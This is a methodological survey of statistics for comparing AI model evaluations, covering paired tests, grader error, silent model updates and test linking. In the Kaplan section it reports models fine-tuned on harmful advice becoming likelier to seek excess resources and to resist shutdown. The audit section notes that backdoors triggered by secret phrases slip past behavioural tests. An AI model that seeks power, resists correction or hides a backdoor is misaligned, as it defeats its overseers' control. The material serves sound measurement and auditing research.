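A common mistake in published error bars is to leave out data variance. Some testers run a whole test several times and report how much the score varies between runs. Because every run uses the same prompts, that spread measures how much the score would vary if those prompts were run again, but not how much it would vary on other prompts of the same kind.

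Wang measured the gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with an accuracy near 50%.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

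Pairing and averaging together help more than either alone. Averaging leaves only data variance, and pairing removes most of that when the same problems are hard for both models.

The gain was even larger for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The paired gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged over five consecutive saved versions of each model. The two models were nearly the same, so the data part of the standard error was about a sixth of the prediction part, which is close to the best case for averaging.

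Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error with one answer per question was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. Readers can use this as a quick check when a publication reports only totals. In the invented example, the standard errors of A's and B's scores are 1.19 and 1.43 points, and the paired standard error lies between them. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not account for related questions.

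Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction variance. Suppose the chance of a right answer on a true/false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A temperature of zero turns each of those chances into either 0 or 1, which removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance. Wang saw a similar trade-off on the programming test CRUXEval, where data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, with about the same total noise. A lower temperature also changes the behaviour that the tester set out to measure.

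### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. To detect a true gap $\delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, testers need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $V$ is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences. In the invented example $V$ is 0.0691, so a true gap of 3 points calls for about 600 prompts. With separate prompts for each version it would take about 1,200 per version. The 400 prompts in the example had only a 63% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and the smallest gap they could detect with 80% power was 3.7 points.

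In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But Miller miscalculates the variance of the difference as 1/9. Under the stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5), it is 1/12, so the answer should be about 730 questions. The number needed for another test depends on that test's variance, which a trial run can estimate.

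Comparing more than two models raises the risk of false alarms. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and testing all six pairs produced at least one "significant" difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of pairs, reduced this to about 4%.

### When samples are too small for the usual interval

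The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, it did so 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

The simulated models had true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the interval is less reliable when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 2% and 100 prompts, a direct calculation shows that the interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time. About 13% of such samples contain no failures, which shrinks the interval to a single point at zero.

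Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single rate. The Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. Updating that assumption with the data gives a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + \text{failures}$ and $1 + \text{passes}$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For one failure in 30 answers, the usual formula gives −3% to 10%, Wilson gives 0.6% to 16.7% and the Bayesian interval is 0.8% to 16.7%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary.

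The exact form of McNemar's test compares two models on the same prompts using only the prompts on which they disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With 28 disagreements, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 20 is 3.6%, while the bell-curve approximation gives 2.2%. With a quarter of the prompts and the same proportions, the split is 2 to 5, and the exact probability is 45%, while the approximation gives 25%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that switches to the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

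McNemar's test gives a probability but no interval for the difference between the two models. Bowyer and colleagues calculate an interval with a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models' results. They also found that intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws the sample at random many times and measures how much the result varies, are too narrow when samples are small. When questions were related, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping worked at every sample size they tried.

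Miller recommends the usual interval and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. The disagreement is mostly about sample size, since the methods give nearly the same intervals once there are thousands of independent questions. Wilson and Beta intervals are just as easy to calculate, so testers lose nothing by using them at every sample size.

### Kaplan's study of drift after fine-tuning

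Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used paired comparisons to find the smallest change in a model's tendencies that a tester can detect. The study covers two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

The main test measured whether a model would take resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed, using 30 questions, each worded six ways. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the replies and counted only a clear "no" to the extra resources as aligned. Another 30 questions tested whether a model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 requests from HarmBench tested refusals. Kaplan calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole questions rather than individual wordings.

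Every version of each model answered every prompt twice. Comparing a version's two sets of answers is a null test, because the true difference is zero and any gap is noise. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each model with a version of it fine-tuned only on correct answers, because harmless fine-tuning can also change behaviour. For example, it lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. The table shows the change in the rate of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points.

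| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. The pattern was the same on new medical questions, where that version gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

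A ceiling effect is part of the explanation. With reasoning on, the reference version gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, and differences are harder to detect near 100%. A rough check using odds suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning off, the 75% dose cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of 5.3. The same factor with reasoning on would have lowered the rate from 96.6% to about 84%, a drop the test would easily have detected.

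Reasoning therefore kept most of the change out of the answers, even when the reasoning was short. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to reduce it, from 23 points to 15, though Kaplan treats that result as exploratory. The drop may have shrunk because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

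At 80% power, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, about 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The last two are larger because rates further from 100% vary more. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is ±2.9. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, it runs from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is ±9.2. Neither change is significant, but only the first interval excludes a 5-point drop.

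These bounds are probably somewhat too tight. The unmodified Qwen's score moved by up to about 3 points between server instances, and the comparisons with reasoning on span several instances. The bounds also come from a bootstrap on 30 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found such small-sample intervals too narrow. Kaplan chose the bounds after taking the measurements, whereas the earlier study that introduced the method, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), set a limit of 0.3 rating points in advance. That study also tested two degraded models whose losses Kaplan had predicted from earlier measurements. The test ranked them correctly, but the predictions were off by about a factor of two, partly because the new run sampled its answers differently. The loss that a known degradation causes in one setting may therefore not carry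 over to another.

Kaplan attributes 73% to 96% of the variability of single replies to the models' own randomness, which resembles Wang's result on correctness tests. Kaplan still recommends more questions rather than more repeats, which can be right when replies are clustered. For Qwen at the 100% dose with reasoning off, the correlation between wordings tripled the variance of the comparison. Randomness and grading noise made up 75% of the variability of single replies there but only about a quarter of the variance of the final result, so repeating the prompts could not have removed more than that quarter.

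The study's main limits are its scale and its single author. It covers two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, two topics of training data, and only one training run for most doses. Kaplan wrote the criteria, reviewed the questions and labelled 20 of the 60 replies used to check the grader, while an AI assistant labelled all 60. The difference between reasoning on and off is far larger than the noise, but larger models may behave differently.

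### When a constant grader's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a grader need not be very accurate to detect change. As long as its errors are the same before and after, they cancel in the comparison, and Kaplan takes the null test as direct evidence. A little algebra shows how far this holds. Let $f$ be a model's true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the grader catches and $u$ the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is $m = u + (s-u)f$, and if $s$ and $u$ are the same for both models,

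$$m_B - m_A = (s-u)(f_B - f_A)$$

Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the constant added by false alarms, but it leaves the true gap multiplied by $s-u$, so a true gap of zero stays zero whatever the grader's accuracy. Kaplan's medical grader marked every known correct answer as safe and caught 77% of known harmful ones. If it was equally accurate on the models' own answers, the measured 40-point gap between reasoning on and off at the 75% dose reflects a true gap of about 52 points.

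For the same reason, the null test cannot support the argument. A grader that decided every answer by coin toss would have $s = u$ and would also pass it. The known doses are better evidence because the measured change grew with the harmful share of the training data.

Cancellation fails when the grader's error rates differ between the models. Suppose two versions both fail 10% of the time and the grader catches 90% of A's failures but only 60% of B's, because B words its bad advice more cautiously. The measured rates are 9% and 6%, and B seems to have improved. The grader is the same program throughout, and only the answers have changed. The GPT-4 programming test is a real case, because the formatting marks that tripped up the judge came only from the newer version. (A grader that changes between two test dates can have the same effect even if the answers stay alike.)

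Kaplan's own data contain a milder case. The grader had to put every reply into a category, including replies that misread the question and took no position. When Kaplan excluded those, an apparent 5-point gain from fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice, measured with reasoning off, fell to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. When a second grader scored one of the two sets of replies from 1 to 7, the same change was slightly negative. The large effects remained. The 30-point drop became 27.5 points and also appeared in the second grader's scores. In this study, grader errors mattered for differences of a few points, and many comparisons of model versions concern differences of that size.

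Testers can check for unequal errors by having people label a random sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and estimating $s$ and $u$ separately for each model. In a paired test, they can also reread both answers to every prompt on which the grader found a difference, which is 28 pairs in the invented example. This would expose false alarms in those pairs, but the grader may also have missed failures by B among the 356 prompts that both versions seemed to pass, so testers need to reread a sample of those answers too.

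## Comparing measurements taken at different times

A paired comparison is easiest to trust when both models answer on the same day, but this is often impossible. A tester may want to compare an old model's results from March with those of a model released in September, and by then much besides the model may have changed.

| What can change | What testers can do about it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Request a snapshot by name, or run their own copy of the weights |
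| Serving system | Send identical prompts on both dates and compare the answers |
| Default reasoning | Set the level explicitly and record how much reasoning took place |
| Tools and web content | Save the tool results from the first date and supply them again |
| Grader | Keep every answer and grade both sets together |
| Users' requests | Use the same prompts on both dates |

These changes can cause session effects, which are shifts in all the results of one testing occasion.

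The serving system is the hardware and software between a request and its answer, including the router that assigns requests to machines and the filters that block unsafe requests. Outsiders cannot see it or hold it fixed. Huang quotes documentation in which Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but says that changes to routing, safety classifiers and sampling may cause "minor differences".

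A change of grader is the easiest change to correct afterwards. If testers kept the March answers, they can remove the dates from these and the September answers and have one grader mark them all in random order. Saved web pages only partly correct for changes to the web, because a new model may look for pages that the old one never opened.

### A model that changed under a fixed name

In a supplement to the study of moral dilemmas, Huang compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart. The comparison covered 768 matched trials with the same model name and effort settings.

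| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Effect of the options' order, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Difference between approval and opposition questions, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

In the same period, the model began refusing the two dilemmas about a vet.

The first row shows that the same requested effort can produce different amounts of reasoning on different dates. Reasoning was off both times in the second row, so it cannot explain the drop there. That drop was measured on only 11 matched groups, so Huang does not consider its size precise, although two larger comparisons gave similar drops of 41% to 48%. The exact match in the third row is probably partly luck, since a model that answers partly at random would rarely reproduce a figure to three decimal places. A tester who had measured only that row would have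 concluded that nothing had changed.

Huang also sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart to see how much answers vary without such a change. Between 97.5% and 98.8% of the answers matched, and the average stance moved by no more than 0.007. A GPT model gave matching answers only 85.6% of the time when Huang repeated the prompts within days, so testers have to measure ordinary variation separately for each model.

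Huang could not identify which part of the serving system had changed. The requests went through a command-line program that added its own text, which was the same on both dates except for date and version stamps. The data therefore show that behaviour changed under a fixed model name, but not that the weights changed. Huang recommends repeating part of the earlier collection before merging data from different dates, and reporting how much the results changed.

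### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

Readings from two dates cannot show whether a model drifted slowly, jumped once or varies from day to day. To find out, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels, all used through their ordinary chat pages. Each time, the chatbots rated the effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, with a confidence rating and a short comment for each. The study collected 16,500 judgments.

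When Vasilyev sent the same prompt twice in a row, the two ratings of an action differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Between consecutive days, the average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Vasilyev thinks most of this increase came from the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs of a day. Vasilyev acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the order from that of the day. Using a different order for the second run of each day would have separated them.

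After the first day, the differences grew slowly. For every configuration except Mistral, ratings 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than ratings one day apart. Mistral's average difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change in the middle of the month.

That change came on 27 September, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them grew from 31 to 90 characters. Both measures then stayed near their new levels.

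For six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote comments that were 16% longer, and rated the reforms as less contested. It then changed back. Claude Opus 5 also behaved unusually on five days between 15 and 21 September, but its reported cutoff did not change. At high effort it rated 8% of actions as having no effect, and at maximum effort 14%, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% on other days. The unusual ratings ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

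Vasilyev checked these changes with permutation tests, which count how often a random division of the days produces as large a difference as the real one. There are 475,020 ways to choose six of Sonnet's 29 usable days, and fewer than one in 10,000 gave such a large difference in comment length. But the test treats days as interchangeable, so its probabilities are too small if neighbouring days resemble each other for other reasons. On one day in the middle of the episode, Sonnet gave its usual January date again, and the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to their usual levels. This is better evidence than the tests, because slow drift would not cause a one-day return.

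Vasilyev had picked out the five Opus days because they looked unusual, so they needed a different test. Vasilyev compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days from then on and still found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures.

A tester who measured Opus 5 at maximum effort on 16 September and its successor on 30 September would have seen the share of zero ratings drop sharply, even if the successor behaved just like Opus 5 on a normal day. The tester would probably have attributed the drop to the new model. Testing on several days reduces this risk. Vasilyev's results apply most directly to chat products, where the provider chooses the model version and system prompt, and less directly to snapshots that a tester requests by name.

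### The GPT-4o result that vanished

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied what an AI agent learns from its grader. The agent chose among 11 strategies, such as answering step by step or using analogies. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from a fixed strategy, and a program then raised or lowered the weight of the strategy that the agent had used. Liu measured how far training on one type of task, A, affected later training on another type, B:

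$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

Here $w_B$ is the list of strategy weights after training on B alone, and $w_{A\to B}$ is the list after training on A and then B. In May 2026, eight runs with text tasks first and visual tasks second gave values from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same snapshot name all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update to the model by OpenAI is the only plausible explanation.

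Eight runs per date are enough to show that the two batches differ. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 results into two groups of eight, and only two of them put the eight highest results in one group and the eight lowest in the other, as happened here. The probability of such a split by chance is therefore about one in 6,400. But the runs in each batch shared the same software and the same route to the model, so together they provide only one observation of whatever changed between the dates, and 80 runs per date would not have fixed this.

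Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, a third-party service that forwards requests, so the snapshot name in the request does not prove which model answered. The zeros also suggest a technical fault. The agent draws its strategies at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end with exactly the same weights unless the weights never changed, which could happen if the program skipped verdicts it could not read. In another of Liu's tests, GPT-4o produced zero variation in the strategy weights and zero accuracy, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact.

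The effect also returned on 27 June, when Liu requested the same snapshot through a different intermediary, DMXAPI. Five runs with the original learning rule averaged 1.25, and none was zero. If a silent update caused the June zeros, either OpenAI reversed it within weeks or the two intermediaries served different versions. Liu lists another DMXAPI result as a completed replication on the official interface, but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted an official replication.

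The results do not justify Liu's conclusion, because a fault in the intermediary or in Liu's program would explain them at least as well as an update would. Liu could have tested these explanations by inspecting the grader's raw replies from June or by sending some of the same comparisons directly to OpenAI.

### Running the models again

The strongest remedy for a gap in time is to run both models again, sending each prompt to both at nearly the same time and choosing at random which model gets it first. Testers can then analyse the results as an ordinary paired comparison. If the serving system changes halfway through, both models will have answered about the same share of their prompts before the change. Running all of A's prompts in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon would not give this protection.

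If testers already have the new model's results, they can rerun only the old snapshot. This shortens the gap between measurements from months to days, but something could still change in those days. The difference between the old model's two readings is also a direct estimate of the session effect on that model. Both remedies require the old model to still be available, which testers can ensure only if they host it themselves.

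### Correcting with a reference model

When the old model is no longer available, testers can still correct for session effects if they tested the same unchanged model, called a reference model, on every occasion. For example, they might test version A in March and version B in September, and test the reference model both times.

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions under test | A: 6% | B: 9% | +3 points |
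| Reference model | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

The reference model did not change, so the tester attributes its 2-point rise to the session and subtracts it:

$$(9 - 6) - (7 - 5) = 1 \text{ point}$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the four readings are independent and use 400 prompts each, the standard error combines all four:

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 + SE_{R,\text{March}}^2 + SE_{R,\text{Sept}}^2} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

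The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9 points, so the corrected comparison does not show which version is better.

Without the correction, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The reference model's 2-point rise has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the session effect is typically $s$ points, the expected squared error is $s^2 + 1.86^2$ without the correction and $2.50^2$ with it, assuming the correction removes the whole effect. The correction therefore reduces the expected squared error when $s$ is larger than about 1.7 points.

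Testers can also make the correction less noisy. Testing the reference model on 1,600 prompts each time would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points. Using the same 400 prompts for all four readings would reduce it to about 1.8 if each pair of readings had a correlation of 0.5. Testers would then calculate the standard error from the double difference for each prompt, as in a paired comparison.

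The method assumes that the session changed the reference model's measured rate by as many points as it would have changed the rate of the model under test. Let $e$ be the change that the session causes in each measured rate between the two dates. The corrected difference is then

$$\text{true difference} + (e_{\text{tested}} - e_{\text{reference}})$$

and only equal session effects cancel. They are often unequal when the serving system changes for one model alone. Each of Vasilyev's three changes affected one provider's product, and Sonnet's change in reported knowledge did not appear in Opus. Gemini would have been a useless reference model for any of them.

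A change of grader can also affect models unequally. Suppose the new grader in the example finds 1.4 times as many failures as the old one. This would explain the reference model's rise from 5% to 7%, but version A's rate would have risen from 6% to 8.4%, so the corrected difference should be 0.6 points, not 1. The error grows when the reference model's failure rate is very different from that of the model under test. If a tested model failed 30% of the time in March, the new grader would find a 42% failure rate in September, but adding the reference model's 2-point rise would give only 32%. Testers should therefore choose a reference model with a failure rate close to that of the models under test. A model that never fails is a poor choice because a more sensitive grader would find no new failures in its answers.

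The reference model also has to stay unchanged. An open model stays unchanged if testers run it on their own machines with the same software each time, but they can't use it to detect changes in another company's serving system. With a hosted snapshot from the tested model's provider, they can detect changes that affect several models, but the snapshot may also change independently. Using both references helps testers find the source of a change. If results change for both, the likely cause is the grader or the testers' own tools, and if they change only for the hosted snapshot, the likely cause is the provider's system.

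Medical statisticians face a similar problem in clinical trials that keep one control group running for years while adding new treatments. Patients who joined the control group before a treatment was added, called non-concurrent controls, may have had different illnesses or care from those who joined later. The safest comparison uses only controls from the same period as the treatment. Including the earlier controls and adjusting for the period gives a more precise result, but it relies on time having affected all groups alike.

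The same adjustment works for AI tests with many dates. The tester estimates one effect $\alpha$ for each model $j$ and one effect $\beta$ for each session $t$, so that the expected rate is

$$m_{jt} = \alpha_j + \beta_t$$

Every unchanged model that appears in two sessions then helps to link them, and the estimate no longer depends on a single reference model.

### Repeated readings and the effect of a time lag

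Without a reference model, testers can only estimate how much readings ordinarily vary and widen the margin of error to match. To do this, they need readings of one unchanged model on several days. Two runs in immediate succession, as in a null test, share a session, so they cannot show how much sessions differ. Testers calculate the variance of the daily rates and subtract the part that chance error would produce. What remains is an estimate of the variance between sessions, which is rough when it comes from only a few days. With five readings, even if there were no chance error and session effects followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those effects would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

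Geoscientists have long avoided the problem by matching measurements in space and time. When they compare a climate model with satellite observations, they can take the model's value at the place and time of each observation, instead of comparing averages that cover different days and regions. The equivalent in an AI test is to give the new model each of the old prompts with the same files, stated date and saved web pages.

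Satellite measurements can also share errors, as results from one testing session can. In *An Error Model for Evaluating the Accuracy of Satellite-Based XCO2 Products*, Yadav, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) check satellite measurements of carbon dioxide against ground stations and separate the errors into a global bias, a systematic part and a random part. Averaging many measurements reduces the random part but does not remove errors that nearby measurements share. Similarly, using more prompts within one session does not remove a session effect.

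When measurements cannot coincide, the expected gap between them depends on how quickly the quantity changes. Let $X_t$ be the session effect at time $t$, and suppose that the series is stationary, meaning that its average and variance stay the same and the correlation $R$ between two readings depends only on the lag $\tau$ between them. With variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of two readings is $\sigma^2R(\tau)$, so

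$$E\big[(X_{t+\tau} - X_t)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2R(\tau) = 2\sigma^2\big(1 - R(\tau)\big)$$

At zero lag, $R$ is 1 and the expected squared gap is zero. Once the readings are uncorrelated, the expected squared gap is $2\sigma^2$, and waiting longer does not increase it.

In *Sampled Together*, Powell, Ruf and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the spacing of satellites. They used a year of readings from a buoy southeast of Hawaii, taken every ten minutes, to estimate how quickly the correlation falls for wind, temperature and other quantities. They calculated that two satellites on the same track should pass no more than 25 minutes apart to keep the error in wind speed below 0.5 metres per second. They warned that this interval would probably be too long in a tropical cyclone, where the wind changes faster. Their formula, $\sigma\sqrt{1-R}$, gives the interpolation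 error. The typical difference between two direct readings is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.7 metres per second at a 25-minute spacing.

For the invented versions A and B, suppose that session effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.2 between March and September. Their typical gap is then

$$\sqrt{2 \times 1.5^2 \times (1 - 0.2)} = 1.9 \text{ points}$$

Combined with the chance error of 1.86 points, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the uncorrected 3-point rise. The 95% interval, which was −0.6 to 6.6 points, widens to −2.2 to 8.2 points.

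The formula fails if the series is not stationary. Mistral's switch to a new service caused a lasting jump, and nobody could have predicted its size from data collected before 27 September. A margin of error based on ordinary variation therefore accounts for routine fluctuations but not for changes caused by replacing the system.

### Tests for a changed model

Statistical tests can help find such replacements. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts to test whether they could have come from the same model. One sample can come from the original weights or from the same service at an earlier date. The test doesn't use a grader, so a change of grader cannot affect the result.

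It rests on a measure of similarity $k$ between two answers. The version that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. For old answers $x$ and new answers $y$ to the same prompt, the distance between the two sources is

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the model has not changed, old and new answers resemble each other as much as the answers within each sample do, and the distance is zero apart from chance variation. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time.

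With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77% against several known alterations. These included quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. The test was much weaker against mild quantisation (16-bit instead of 32-bit precision). It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles.

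Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. Testers therefore can't assume that a commercial service runs an open model as published. To use the method over time, testers need to save a set of answers before they suspect a change.

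Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behaviour, such as toxic language. A grader scores the old and new models' answers to each prompt from 0 to 1. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the scores will differ:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

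Here $W$ is the stake, $b$ and $b'$ are the old and new models' scores, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores to bet on. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the tester will accept. If the real change is within that tolerance, the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, which an ordinary significance test does not allow.

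Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The test is not designed to catch highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If no test prompt contains that phrase, the answers look normal.

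Neither method shows whether a change is harmful. Richter and colleagues also compared Llama 3, which had an average translation score of 0.17, with Aya-23-8B, which scored 0.30. The test correctly detected a change in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts, but the change was an improvement.

The size of a change doesn't reliably show how harmful it is. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance measure was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy, explaining 39% of the variation. Some pairs of versions were far apart even though both had accuracies below 10%. In one such pair, the first version wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense. When a test detects a change, testers still have to grade both sets of answers for the behaviour they care about.

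## Comparing results from different test sets

Sometimes two models took different tests and testers cannot rerun either model. Suppose model A scored 55% on an old test before its developer shut the model down, and model B scored 39% on the test that replaced it. The new test may be harder, so these scores do not show which model is better. To compare them, testers need to convert scores on one test into the corresponding scores on the other, which is called linking. Exam specialists call it equating when the two tests measure the same thing closely enough for the converted scores to be interchangeable.

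If two tests are random draws from the same pool of questions, their difficulty differs only by chance, so their results can be compared directly. Otherwise, the tests need to share some questions, or some of the same models need to take both.

### Linking through common questions

If the two tests share some questions, testers can make a paired comparison of A and B on those questions. There are often too few shared questions for a precise answer, so exam boards also use them as anchors to find out how much harder one test is than the other. If A and B did equally well on the shared questions, the 16-point gap between their total scores would probably come from a difference in difficulty between the remaining questions.

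Anchors work only if they are as hard for later test-takers as for earlier ones. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, link successive quarters of Duolingo's English test. They fit a line relating the shared questions' difficulties in two quarters, then discard the 10% of questions furthest from the line and refit, repeating this up to five times. Individual questions may still get easier or harder, as long as the changes cancel out across the set.

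Even this weaker condition can fail in AI tests. If the old questions have leaked into B's training data, all the anchors become easier for B. The screening would then find no outliers, and the link would overstate B's ability.

When two exams share no questions, exam boards can adjust for other information about the test-takers, such as school grades. According to *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026), this works only if people with the same grades would have the same spread of scores in both groups. The paper's simulations show that the adjustment can introduce bias when it relies on scores from another exam that also came in different versions. AI testers would run the same risk if they adjusted for a third benchmark that the developers of A and B had run with different settings.

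### Linking through common models

AI tests are more likely to have models in common. Suppose three other models took both tests.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Common model 1 | 40 | 25 |
| Common model 2 | 50 | 33 |
| Common model 3 | 60 | 41 |
| A | 55 | 37 (converted) |
| B | – | 39 |

Every 10 points on the old test correspond to 8 on the new one, which gives

$$\text{new} = 0.8 \times \text{old} - 7$$

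A's score of 55 therefore corresponds to 37 on the new test, 2 points below B's. The common models link the two tests in the same way that a reference model links testing sessions. Because there are several common models, we can use them to detect a change of scale as well as a shift.

The scores of models that took both tests rarely lie exactly on a line. Linear equating draws a line through the point given by their average scores on the two tests, with a slope equal to the standard deviation of their new scores divided by that of their old scores. An ordinary regression of new scores on old ones gives a flatter line whenever the points scatter, which pulls the converted scores of strong models down towards the average.

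The line is supported by data only for old scores between 40 and 60, the range of the common models. Extending it to an old score of 70 gives 49, but this is extrapolation. A different curve can fit the same three models about as well and give another answer. For example, a straight line between the log-odds of the scores, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, passes within half a point of all three models and can never predict a score below 0% or above 100%.

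| Old score | Converted by the straight line | Converted by log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 37 | 37 |
| 70 | 49 | 51 |
| 90 | 65 | 78 |

If A had scored 70 on the old test and B 50 on the new one, the choice of curve would determine which ranked higher.

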